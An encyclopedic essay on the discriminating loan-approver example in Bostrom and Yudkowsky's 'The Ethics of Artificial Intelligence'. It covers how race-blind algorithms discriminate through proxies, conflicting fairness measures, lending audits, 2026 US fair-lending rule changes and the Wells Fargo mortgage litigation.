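# The Discriminating Loan Approver in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

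## The loan example and the chapter it opens

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the loan example, an imagined case in which a bank uses a machine learning system to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The system, which derives its own decision rule from data, rejects black applicants even though applicants' race is not among its inputs. The chapter goes on to cover the wider range of moral problems that thinking machines might raise, including those posed by minds far more capable than any human's. When it was written, Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

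Bostrom's website carried a draft of the chapter dated 2011 and marked as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. The programmer Pendleton (2011) quoted the loan example at length in a blog post of September 22 that year, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, and dated the paper to that summer. The handbook, edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, came out in 2014 with Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) as its fifteenth chapter. The opening paragraph is the same in both versions, so 2011 is the fair date for judging what the example anticipated. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are jointly credited with the whole chapter, though a forum commenter guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the part about the bank.

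### The case, step by step

A rejected applicant sues the bank, alleging that its algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. This was part of its reason for adopting the system. However, the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. And when someone submits applications from ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated as apparently equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

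The falling approval rate would not prove much by itself, because approvals may have dropped for everybody or the mix of applicants may have changed. The ten applicants are better evidence, because the panel rated them about equally qualified. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not say how many of the ten were white. If five were, and the algorithm had approved five applicants at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five white applicants.

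It also matters that the applicants are genuine. If an investigator had submitted one file twice and changed only the entry for race, both copies would have received the same decision, because a blinded algorithm never receives that entry. The bank would then have looked innocent. Genuine applicants have real histories, and whatever affects the algorithm's decisions must be somewhere in them.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that an auditor might find that the algorithm uses the address information of applicants who were born, or used to live, in mostly poverty-stricken areas. Such an address would be a proxy, a recorded fact that carries information about an attribute the system never receives. They later mention another possibility, a first name "strongly associated with deadbeats". They do not commit to either explanation. The cause of the pattern stays open because they also do not say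 what data the algorithm learned from, or whether it learned to predict who repays or to copy the decisions of past loan officers.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that whether anyone could find the cause of the discrimination depends on the kind of system the bank bought. They name four kinds and cite a textbook instead of defining them.

- A **neural network** passes an applicant's data, in the form of numbers, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and hands a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. What the network has learned is then spread over a great many weights, and no single one of them means "distrust this neighborhood".
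- A **genetic algorithm** breeds its solution. It scores a crowd of candidate procedures, keeps the best, makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the survivors, and repeats this for many generations. The winner scores well, but nobody designed it and it need not have a layout that a person could follow.
- A **decision tree** is a branching series of questions about recorded facts. Is the applicant's income above a certain figure? Has she ever lived in this district? Each answer leads to another question and in the end to a decision, so an inspector can trace the path that any one applicant took.
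- A **Bayesian network** is a diagram in which arrows link the facts that bear directly on one another, with a table of probabilities for each fact. From an applicant's file it yields a probability, for instance that she will default. If an arrow runs from former address to default, an inspector can see it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or a product of directed evolution, it may prove nearly impossible to understand why, "or even how", it is judging applicants by race. A decision tree or Bayesian network is much more transparent to a programmer. They treat this as a difference of degree and do not ask whether a tree large enough for a real bank would still be easy to audit.

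### What the algorithm inherits

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that some machines raise no new moral question. Designing a robot arm that will not crush people who stray into its reach is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa. The arm requires new programming, but it has to meet the familiar standard that a product should not injure the people near it, and everybody already knows what failure looks like. The loan approver differs in the type of work it does, not in being more dangerous, since the arm could kill someone and the loan approver can only turn down an application. An algorithm that takes on cognitive work with social dimensions, work that humans used to do, "inherits the social requirements".

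That phrase compresses an argument. With its steps written out, one of which the authors leave unstated, it goes like this:

1. Deciding on a mortgage is cognitive work with social dimensions, and humans have done it until now.
2. Society holds people who do such work to certain requirements. Someone should be able to find out the reasons for a decision, for example, and someone should answer for it.
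3. (Unstated.) These requirements attach to the work, whoever or whatever does it.
4. Algorithms are taking over such work.
5. Therefore the requirements apply to those algorithms, and the people who design them must take the requirements into account.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the word "inherits" takes for granted. The only support for that step is the example of a borrower with a seemingly excellent application whom every bank in the world turns down, for reasons nobody knows or can find out "even in principle". Her complaint would be just as good against a human committee that kept no records, which is some reason to think the requirement applies to the work, whoever or whatever does it.

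Some of the requirements may exist only because of human failings. The public wants incorruptible officials because officials can take bribes, but a program has no use for money. Bostrom and Yudkowsky adapt this requirement by asking that algorithms be robust against people who search for flaws to exploit. That seems right, but it means that the requirements don't automatically carry over to machines. Someone has to work out what purpose each requirement served and what would serve it in a machine.

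Many human loan officers also could not give an honest account of why they turned somebody down. This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky present their criteria as ones that apply to humans in social functions, without claiming that humans meet them. They conclude only that designers must *consider* these criteria in an algorithm meant to replace human judgment. A bank that weighed transparency against accuracy and gave up some transparency would be acting consistently with that conclusion.

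Bostrom and Yudkowsky's full list has six entries: transparency, auditability, predictability, incorruptibility, responsibility and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Transparency is the degree to which someone inspecting a system can understand how it reaches its decisions. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check the system's conduct, by inspecting it or by testing what it decides. Predictability lets the people subject to a system foresee its decisions and plan around them. Incorruptibility is the list's term for robustness against manipulation, and responsibility means that people can find the person who answers for a decision. The sixth entry is partly a joke, but the borrower whom no bank will accept is a fair illustration of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the list a small sample and add that its entries might not appear in a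 machine learning journal concerned with how an algorithm scales up to more computers.

Fairness is not on the list, which is odd because the list grows out of a case of racial discrimination. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead draw directly from the bank example the lesson that algorithms should be "transparent to inspection". Presumably they take it as settled that discrimination is wrong, and see avoiding it as one of the existing requirements on lenders that also apply to the algorithm. But they never say what would make a loan approver fair, such as whether it should approve both groups at the same rate or only treat equally qualified people alike.

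The mortgage example returns once, near the end of the chapter. In the section on superintelligence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the stakes are no longer on an individual scale, such as "mortgage unjustly disapproved, house catches fire, person-agent mistreated". Each item refers back to an earlier part of the chapter. The bank opens the section on present-day algorithms, a toaster that may set fire to a cloth appears in the section on general-purpose AI, and the mistreated agent belongs to the discussion of whether machines could have moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast these harms with the extinction of humanity. The loan example is therefore at the lowest level of harm in the chapter, but the word "unjustly" shows that they regard the refusal as a wrong and not merely as a puzzle.

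In their conclusion, Bostrom and Yudkowsky repeat the lesson of the loan example without mentioning the example. They write that algorithms may fill social roles, which implies "new design requirements like transparency and predictability". They begin the same paragraph by conceding that current AI raises few ethical issues that the design of cars or power plants does not. This is a little inconsistent with the first section, where they remark that the bank's situation might be happening as they write.

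### What was already in print

A similar case had occurred decades earlier at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had practiced racial and sexual discrimination in admissions, and in March 1988 the *British Medical Journal* ran an editorial on the finding, *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). The editorial, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, traces the discrimination to a computer program. Dr. Franglen, a member of staff, had written it to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and the school hoped that it would also remove inconsistencies. He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form did not mention race, so the program deduced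 it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview as a result.

Birthplace and name are the same facts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky would later suggest. But the St George's program inferred race as part of how it scored people, rather than picking it up through a proxy while its owners believed race played no role. People could also have read and understood the program. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff had no idea what it contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. Two senior lecturers, Dr. Burke and Dr. Collier, finally alerted the Commission in December 1986. The program had gone on discriminating for years because hardly anyone looked or spoke up, which suggests that transparency does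 little good without somebody whose job is to use it.

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories, which Abeba Birhane summarizes in her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when a system is used. The St George's program clearly shows preexisting bias. The imagined bank's case could fit any of the three categories, because the chapter gives few details about it.

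Published work on credit had also refuted the bank's defense that a system blind to race cannot discriminate by race. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed that removing the discriminatory attributes from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. They gave a formal account of redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighborhoods because of who lives there, and tested their method on German credit records. The longer 2010 version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, works through an example with made-up figures that closely resembles the auditor's discovery in the chapter.

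Suppose that past decisions put 25% of all New Yorkers in the bad credit class, but 95% of the people in one neighborhood. The records do not mention race, but census data show that 80% of the people in that neighborhood are black. Out of every 100 residents, only 5 are not in the bad class. Even if all 5 are black, they make up only about 6% of the 80 black residents, so at least about 94% of the black residents must be in the bad class. This is more than 3.7 times the citywide rate, and the analyst has established it without knowing anyone's race. Ruggieri and colleagues also warned that a model trained on historical decisions may turn old prejudices into general rules, hidden so deep in the classifier that nobody is aware of them.

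The first version of *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), appeared in April 2011, a few months before Pendleton came across the chapter. One of its two running examples is a bank that sorts loan applicants. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues called the bank's defense "fairness through blindness" and rejected it because other data often contain "redundant encodings" of the hidden attribute, which can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has noticed them. They proposed instead that similar people should receive similar treatment. Somebody has to specify, openly and for the task at hand, how different any two applicants are, and the odds that the system gives them may differ by no more than that. This is an answer to the question that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not address, although it moves much of the difficulty into deciding who counts as similar.

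Dwork and colleagues considered how a bank might answer the charge that it refused someone a loan for belonging to a minority. The bank could point to an obviously better-qualified applicant from the majority whom it also refused. But it could refuse one such applicant on purpose and use that case to rebut every complaint. The researchers concluded that explaining decisions in general "seems quite difficult".

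Earlier work had already shown that blinding can fail, including in lending. By October 2011 the field was large enough that Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, a group that included computer scientists and lawyers, published a roadmap for its research, *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (2011). The chapter's own contribution is the argument from inherited requirements. Under this argument, discrimination is one symptom of a broader problem, and algorithms should also meet several requirements that the technical papers on discrimination were not about, such as being predictable and having a person responsible for them.

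There is no sign that Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew on this research, and neither the draft nor the published chapter lists any of these works in its references. Some of the researchers were also unaware of one another's work. Three years after the paper from Pisa, Dwork and colleagues wrote in that first version that they knew of no other work on fairness in classification. It is just as hard to show that the chapter influenced the research. The history in the OECS entry does not mention the chapter. It begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s, and continues through Friedman and Nissenbaum to the surge of academic work in the early 2010s and the press investigations that followed. Pendleton took the bank example as a puzzle about debugging. It reminded him of database software that picks its own strategy for answering a query,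 where it can be quite hard to work out why it picked a bad one.

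## How a system that never sees race can discriminate by race

The bank's defense in the loan example is a short argument:

1. The system is not given applicants' race.
2. What a system is not given cannot affect its decisions.
3. So race cannot affect this system's decisions, and it cannot discriminate by race.

Nobody in the story doubts that the bank blinded its algorithm to race. The mistake is in premise 2. A teacher who marks essays with the names removed may still recognize the handwriting. Similarly, the algorithm may still use information related to an applicant's race. Many American cities were segregated, so her race may have affected where she grew up, which may in turn affect the algorithm's decision. Her old address is then a proxy for race, and it stays in her file even when the bank hides her race from the algorithm.

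### A worked example

Suppose 500 black and 500 white people apply for mortgages, and 300 of the black applicants and 100 of the white ones have lived in a certain poor district. People from the district repay 85% of the time and everybody else 95% of the time, whatever their race. The bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and knows only where applicants have lived, so it rejects everyone who has lived in the district.

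| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Have lived in the district | 300 | 100 |
| Have not | 200 | 400 |
| Approved | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
| Would have repaid | 445 | 465 |
| Would have repaid but rejected | 255 (57%) | 85 (18%) |
| Repayment among approved borrowers | 95% | 95% |

Race has no effect on repayment here, and the algorithm never receives it, yet a white applicant is twice as likely to get a loan. A panel of human judges that ignored former addresses could easily pick ten "equally qualified" applicants of whom this bank would accept the white ones and reject the black ones, as happens in the chapter.

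The same decisions could also result from past discrimination. Suppose instead that living in the district has nothing to do with repayment, and that the bank's loan officers used to approve every white applicant and no black ones. An algorithm learns to copy them from records that leave out race. In those records, the officers approved 100 of the 400 applicants from the district (25%) and 400 of the 600 others (67%). If the algorithm approves anyone whom the officers would more likely than not have approved, it rejects everyone from the district and accepts everyone else, as before. The address matters only because it helps to tell black applicants from white ones. The approval rates are identical in both cases, so someone has to find out how well people from the district repay to know which case is true.

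### Why measures of fairness conflict

In the version where the address does predict repayment, 95% of approved borrowers repay, whether they are black or white, so the bank can truthfully say that its approvals mean the same thing for both groups. But black applicants can correctly object that, among applicants who would have repaid, the bank rejects 57% of the black ones and only 18% of the white ones.

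A dispute of this form became famous in 2016. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both races. Two papers from that year showed that the same conflict can arise with other tools.

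Alexandra Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from simple bookkeeping. Applied to lending, let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *V* the share of its approved applicants who repay, *T* the share of its would-be repayers whom the bank approves, and *F* the share of its would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. Then

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*.

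If *V* is the same for two groups and *p* is not, then *T* and *F* cannot both be the same, unless the bank approves nobody or none of its borrowers default. In the worked example, *V* is 95% for both groups, but *p* is 89% for black applicants and 93% for white ones. The bank approves 43% of black applicants who would repay and 82% of white ones (*T*). By the formula, it also approves 18% of black applicants who would default and 57% of white ones (*F*).

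Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 85% of the people given a score of 85% repay. Would-be repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and so should would-be defaulters.

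The worked example shows why these conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals the share of the group who repay. If would-be repayers also have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and would-be defaulters have the same average score, *x*, then 0.89*y* + 0.11*x* = 0.89 for black applicants and 0.93*y* + 0.07*x* = 0.93 for white applicants. Subtracting the equations gives *y* − *x* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0, which means the scores predict perfectly who will repay. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can hold together only if both groups repay at the same rate.

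A bank therefore cannot resolve the conflict by building a somewhat better model or by approving 80% of each group. To approve 80% of each group without rejecting any white applicants it now accepts, it would have to know which applicants were black and lend to 200 of the black applicants from the district. Repayment among its black borrowers would then fall to 90%.

### If the address really does predict default

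Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not say whether the bank should stop using applicants' addresses if they are a good predictor of default.

The lender has a reasonable case for carrying on. Its job is to predict repayment, and it holds everyone to the same 90% standard. A default also hurts the borrower, who may lose her home. The lender did not make the district poor, and if it lends there at a loss, its other customers or its owners will have to pay for it.

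Critics can reply that 340 of the 400 people this bank rejected would have repaid. An applicant also can't change where she was born the way she can pay off a debt. The district may be poor partly because banks refused to lend there for decades, in which case the bank is treating the results of old discrimination as neutral evidence. And the bank will be slow to discover its mistakes, because it can't observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

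Whether the bank can justify using addresses depends largely on whether it could measure something better. Suppose half the district's applicants of each race have steady work and repay 95% of the time, while the other half repay 75% of the time, so the average is still 85%. A bank that asked about work could approve 200 more people at no extra risk. Its approval rate would rise from 40% to 70% for black applicants and from 80% to 90% for white ones. If the bank could easily ask and chooses not to, the fact that addresses predict default is a poor excuse. If nothing better than the address is available, the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of the district's poverty, which statistics can't settle.

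US law has long distinguished disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how a disparate-impact claim proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a policy that produces a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only purpose courts have accepted for gaps in lending is judging creditworthiness. Under the federal credit rules that applied until 2026, a justified policy could still be unlawful if the lender could have met the same need about as well with less disparity.

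The bank in the worked example has not committed disparate treatment, unless it chose to use addresses in order to keep black applicants out. It would still have to answer a disparate-impact claim, because it approves black applicants at half the white rate. It could probably show that addresses bear on creditworthiness, and the outcome would then depend on whether asking about work was a practical alternative. Even if everything in the bank's defense in the chapter were true, it would answer only the charge of disparate treatment.

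### Evidence from real loans

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied this in practice, using US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted which borrowers would default, first with a traditional statistical formula and then with a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. The machine learning method gave a lower risk of default than the formula for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of black and Hispanic borrowers.

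The researchers considered two explanations. A more powerful model might be better at working out borrowers' race from other facts, which they called triangulation, or it might be more flexible, and so better at finding real but complicated links between those facts and default. They attributed most of the change to flexibility, so removing proxies for race would not have undone most of the effect. This is closer to the version of the worked example in which the address truly predicts default than to the one in which it stands in for race. When they simulated a market that used the newer model, slightly more people got loans and the gap in approvals narrowed a little, but the gap in interest rates widened. These predictions are about people who already had mortgages, so they are weak evidence about applicants whom lenders had turned away.

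Coots and colleagues had rarer data, all the information that a large online lender used to assess risk. The lender makes unsecured personal loans, and no human takes part in its decisions. The researchers compared the profit earned on loans to different groups, using 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, so if one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably been charging that group too much for its risk.

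Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So black borrowers and men got relatively good deals, and women relatively bad ones. For race, this is the reverse of the loan example. The lender's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain the result, because black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and should have been more profitable. Shopping around does not seem to explain it either, because the researchers found the same pattern when they estimated what would have happened if every applicant had accepted the first offer.

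The likely cause was inaccurate risk estimates. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same facts, without race or gender. It underestimated the risk of default for black borrowers and overestimated it for women. This can happen with any blinded model. Suppose, in the worked example, that black applicants from the district repaid 83% of the time and white applicants 91%. The average would still be 85%, and a blinded model would predict that rate for all of them, which is slightly too high for the black applicants and too low for the white ones.

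When the researchers added race and gender to the substitute model's inputs, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Overall, it was barely better at telling defaulters from repayers. But approvals would have fallen by 3 percentage points for black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and black borrowers' average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. Using such a model would probably narrow the gaps in profit, but it would be illegal because it is disparate treatment. A lender in this position may therefore be unable to ignore race and gender while charging people according to their true risk.

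The audit tests prices but not approvals, so a lender that turned away black applicants at random but priced its remaining loans accurately would pass. It covers one lender and no mortgages. The lender was not allowed to collect applicants' race, so race had to be estimated from surnames and places of residence. Even so, the audit is good evidence that blinding can shift costs in either direction, and that nobody can tell from blinding alone which group will be worse off.

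### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Some researchers think these comparisons start from the wrong question. Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is not a property of algorithms. He thinks the question of whether an algorithm is fair can be read in two ways. It may be about the algorithm's statistics, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Or it may be about the whole system that makes the decision, including the institution, the people subject to it and the society around them. In that case nobody can answer it by looking at the algorithm.

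Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he says, it would still be an open question whether courts should lock people up for crimes they have not committed yet. He says companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but never let outsiders check whether it can predict who will do the job well. He thinks democratic politics should decide how much inequality between groups is acceptable, and that no mathematical definition can take its place.

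Much of this applies to the bank. An audit of error rates would not show whether a rejected applicant can appeal or whether she could go to another lender. Narayanan's complaint that reformers have neglected explanations and appeals is also close to the chapter's list of requirements, which is mostly about how institutions should treat people.

But "category error" seems too strong. A car's safety also depends on the driver and the road, but its brakes can still be faulty. At the lender that Coots and colleagues studied, the model's output set the price with no human in between, so an error in the model directly affected what women paid. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics, and he lists a few cases in which finding a biased algorithm led to a remedy, such as when Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender. His argument works better against treating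 a good score on a fairness measure as proof of justice than against measuring fairness at all.

### The law at the end of 2026

The bank's defense has recently gained legal force. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. Since 1977 the regulation had recognized disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on April 22, 2026. The change took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

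The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. It still covers neutral-looking criteria that act as proxies, but only if somebody "designed or applied" them intending to favor or harm a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under the new wording, a bank that used addresses in order to exclude black applicants would still be breaking the rule, but a bank that blinded its algorithm to race in good faith and never checked the results would not. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

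The government's main argument against this kind of liability is that it leads to the racial discrimination it is supposed to prevent. HUD (2026), the US housing department, made this argument in August when it proposed to remove similar rules for organizations that receive its funding. HUD argued that an organization may not know about a disparity until it investigates, and that the threat of a lawsuit then pushes it to take race into account to even out the results. The worked example partly supports this, because the bank could not approve 80% of each group without looking at race. But the bank could replace the address with a question about steady work, which treats nobody differently because of race. The objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires lenders to look for alternatives like that one.

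Two groups of organizations have sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29, as their lawyers announced in NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The new rule applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

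The rejected applicant in the loan example would still have a claim, because she wanted a mortgage and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the Inclusive Communities Project, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the interpretation to the courts. This was still a proposal in August, and deleting the regulations would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

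Borrowers like those in the fintech audit are in a weaker position because the Fair Housing Act does not cover most personal loans. They would have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit act. Several states, including New York, California and Massachusetts, have strong laws against credit discrimination. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable, and NFHA (2026) reports that they intend to keep enforcing them.

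## Reading the model and testing it from outside

A rejected applicant with a good legal claim still needs evidence. Her experts can inspect the model, if the bank allows it, or test it by submitting applications and comparing the decisions. In the loan example, a test with ten applicants shows that the algorithm accepts white people and rejects black people, and an auditor who reads the algorithm may then find out why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list transparency and auditability separately without saying how they differ. One difference is that a bank could let outsiders test a model that nobody can read, or keep a readable model secret.

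### What ten applicants can show

If five of the ten applicants are white, an algorithm that approved five people at random would produce the chapter's result, approving only the white applicants, an average of once in 252 tries, because there are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten. This test can be done without inspecting the model, and it works as well on a neural network as on a decision tree.

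The figure applies only if the applicant's lawyers chose the ten people in advance and ran the test once. If they submitted 100 batches of ten and told the court about only the most striking one, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one batch came out this way by luck.

A test this small would also often miss discrimination. The bank in the worked example approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of black ones. If a tester picked five applicants of each race at random from its pool, the bank would accept all the white applicants and reject all the black ones only about 1 time in 39. Even if the tester also counted any other gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the test would detect this bank's discrimination only about 1 time in 7. Ten applicants are enough to catch a bank as extreme as the one in the chapter, but an unremarkable result would not rule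 out discrimination.

The bank will probably argue that its algorithm used relevant information that the human judges missed. In the worked example, this would be true if the panel ignored former addresses. The judges could also err in the other direction. If they were harder on black applicants, those they rated as equal to white applicants would actually be stronger, and the algorithm's decisions would look even worse. So the result depends on what the judges meant by "equally qualified", and it doesn't show the cause.

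A paired test doesn't need judges. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only a signal of race, usually the name. If the two copies get different answers often enough, the name must be the reason. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending employers résumés with either typically black or typically white names.

But the bank in the worked example would pass a paired test, because both copies would have the same former address. A paired test detects whether the model reacts to what the tester changed, so it gives good evidence of disparate treatment but not of disparate impact.

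### Whether a readable model gives the answer

Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast readable decision trees with unreadable neural networks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more forceful case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. Her term "black box" covers both models too complicated to understand and models that a company keeps secret.

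Rudin thinks that a bank using a simple model would often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts in columns, as in a loan file. Many different models usually fit the same records about equally well, and she argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. In one of her examples, three rules using only age, sex and the number of past offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending.

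She also objects to the common compromise of keeping a black box and adding a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, the company could use the simpler model instead. If it doesn't, it explains some decisions wrongly, and a rejected borrower can't tell whether hers is one of them.

This is a strong case for small models, but it doesn't show that decision trees are transparent. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million endpoints. An inspector could still follow one applicant's path and tell her why the bank turned her down. But discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, and nobody can see that by reading a million paths. A neural network with three weights would be easier to understand than such a tree. Size seems to matter at least as much as the type of model, and "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"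 considers only the type.

Someone who only reads a model can misjudge it, even if the model is small. Suppose almost everyone who lived in the poor district also went to one of its schools. An algorithm trained on one batch of the bank's records might produce a decision tree that uses addresses, while the same algorithm trained on another batch might produce one that uses schools. The two trees would look different but reject nearly the same people. An auditor checking for addresses would object to one tree and approve the other. Making the bank delete both facts might not help much either, if other facts in the file carry the same information.

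An auditor has to apply a rule to people to find out how it affects them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that regulators test a lender's finished model before the lender uses it, by running it on a fixed set of applicants and comparing the results by race. Nobody could test human loan officers this way, because their decisions don't exist until they make them. A regulator could use the same applicants for every lender and could know their race even where the lender isn't allowed to ask.

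The test's result would depend heavily on the choice of applicants. The rule in the worked example produces a large racial gap in that example's pool, but it would approve everyone in a town where nobody had ever lived in the poor district. The regulator would also have to keep its test set secret, or lenders could adjust their models to do well on it. Somebody would still have to decide which applicants count as equally qualified, the same difficulty the chapter's panel of judges faced.

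### The Wells Fargo case

The closest real counterpart to the chapter's lawsuit began in February 2022, when a black borrower from Georgia sued Wells Fargo over its mortgage lending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Braxton v. Wells Fargo Bank* recounts figures that Bloomberg published in March 2022 on refinancing applications from 2020. Wells Fargo had approved 72% of its white applicants and 47% of its black applicants, while other lenders together had approved 71% of their black applicants. Wells Fargo approved its highest-income black applicants at about the same rate as its lowest-income white applicants.

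Five more lawsuits followed, and in January 2023 the court merged all six. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, the borrowers accused the bank of "digital redlining," saying its algorithms drew on historical data and worsened existing racial disparities.

On August 5, 2025, Judge James Donato ruled on whether the borrowers could sue together as a class, which they expected to include at least 119,100 people. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2025), sets out how the bank's system worked, mostly from the sworn statements of bank employees:

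- A program called CORE guided each application through the process and displayed information to staff. It did not make lending decisions.
- The Risk Engine applied tens of thousands of separate rules, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for one type of loan. Its largest part, which put each application in a credit risk class, held 14,000 rules and used more than 1,300 data attributes.
- The Enhanced Credit Score came from two scorecards, one for government loans and one for conventional loans. The bank said that neither used artificial intelligence, that each would fit on two or three sheets of paper, and that a person could calculate an applicant's score by hand.
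- Human underwriters made the final decision.

By the chapter's standards, these parts are very transparent. The scorecards are simpler than most decision trees, and anyone can read a rule about a minimum credit score. Yet the borrowers said the bank itself could not identify what was driving the racial disparity. As with the million-endpoint tree, people can understand each rule without knowing what 14,000 of them do together.

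The two sides mostly agreed about the outside evidence. Amanda Kurzendoerfer, the borrowers' expert, compared approval rates after adjusting for key underwriting factors and still found a significant gap in favor of white applicants. Marsha Courchane, the bank's expert, did not substantially dispute the gap, but said it could not show why the bank had turned people down. She said somebody would have to read at least a sample of the files to see whether the bank had good reasons.

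Donato refused to certify a class. To sue together, the borrowers needed a common answer to why the bank had rejected them. To bring a disparate-impact claim, they also needed to show that a particular policy had caused the gap. He found no evidence connecting the bank's system to the gap. The borrowers said that the bank had found three possible proxies for race in its scorecards: serious negative marks on a credit report, the average age of the accounts in it, and recent credit inquiries. Donato replied that the borrowers, not the bank, had to prove the cause.

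He also thought the 14,000 rules counted against the borrowers, because a system that complex may have rejected different people for different reasons. He added that complexity alone does not rule out a class action. Still, this reasoning gives lenders an unfortunate incentive to use more complicated systems, which may make them harder to sue.

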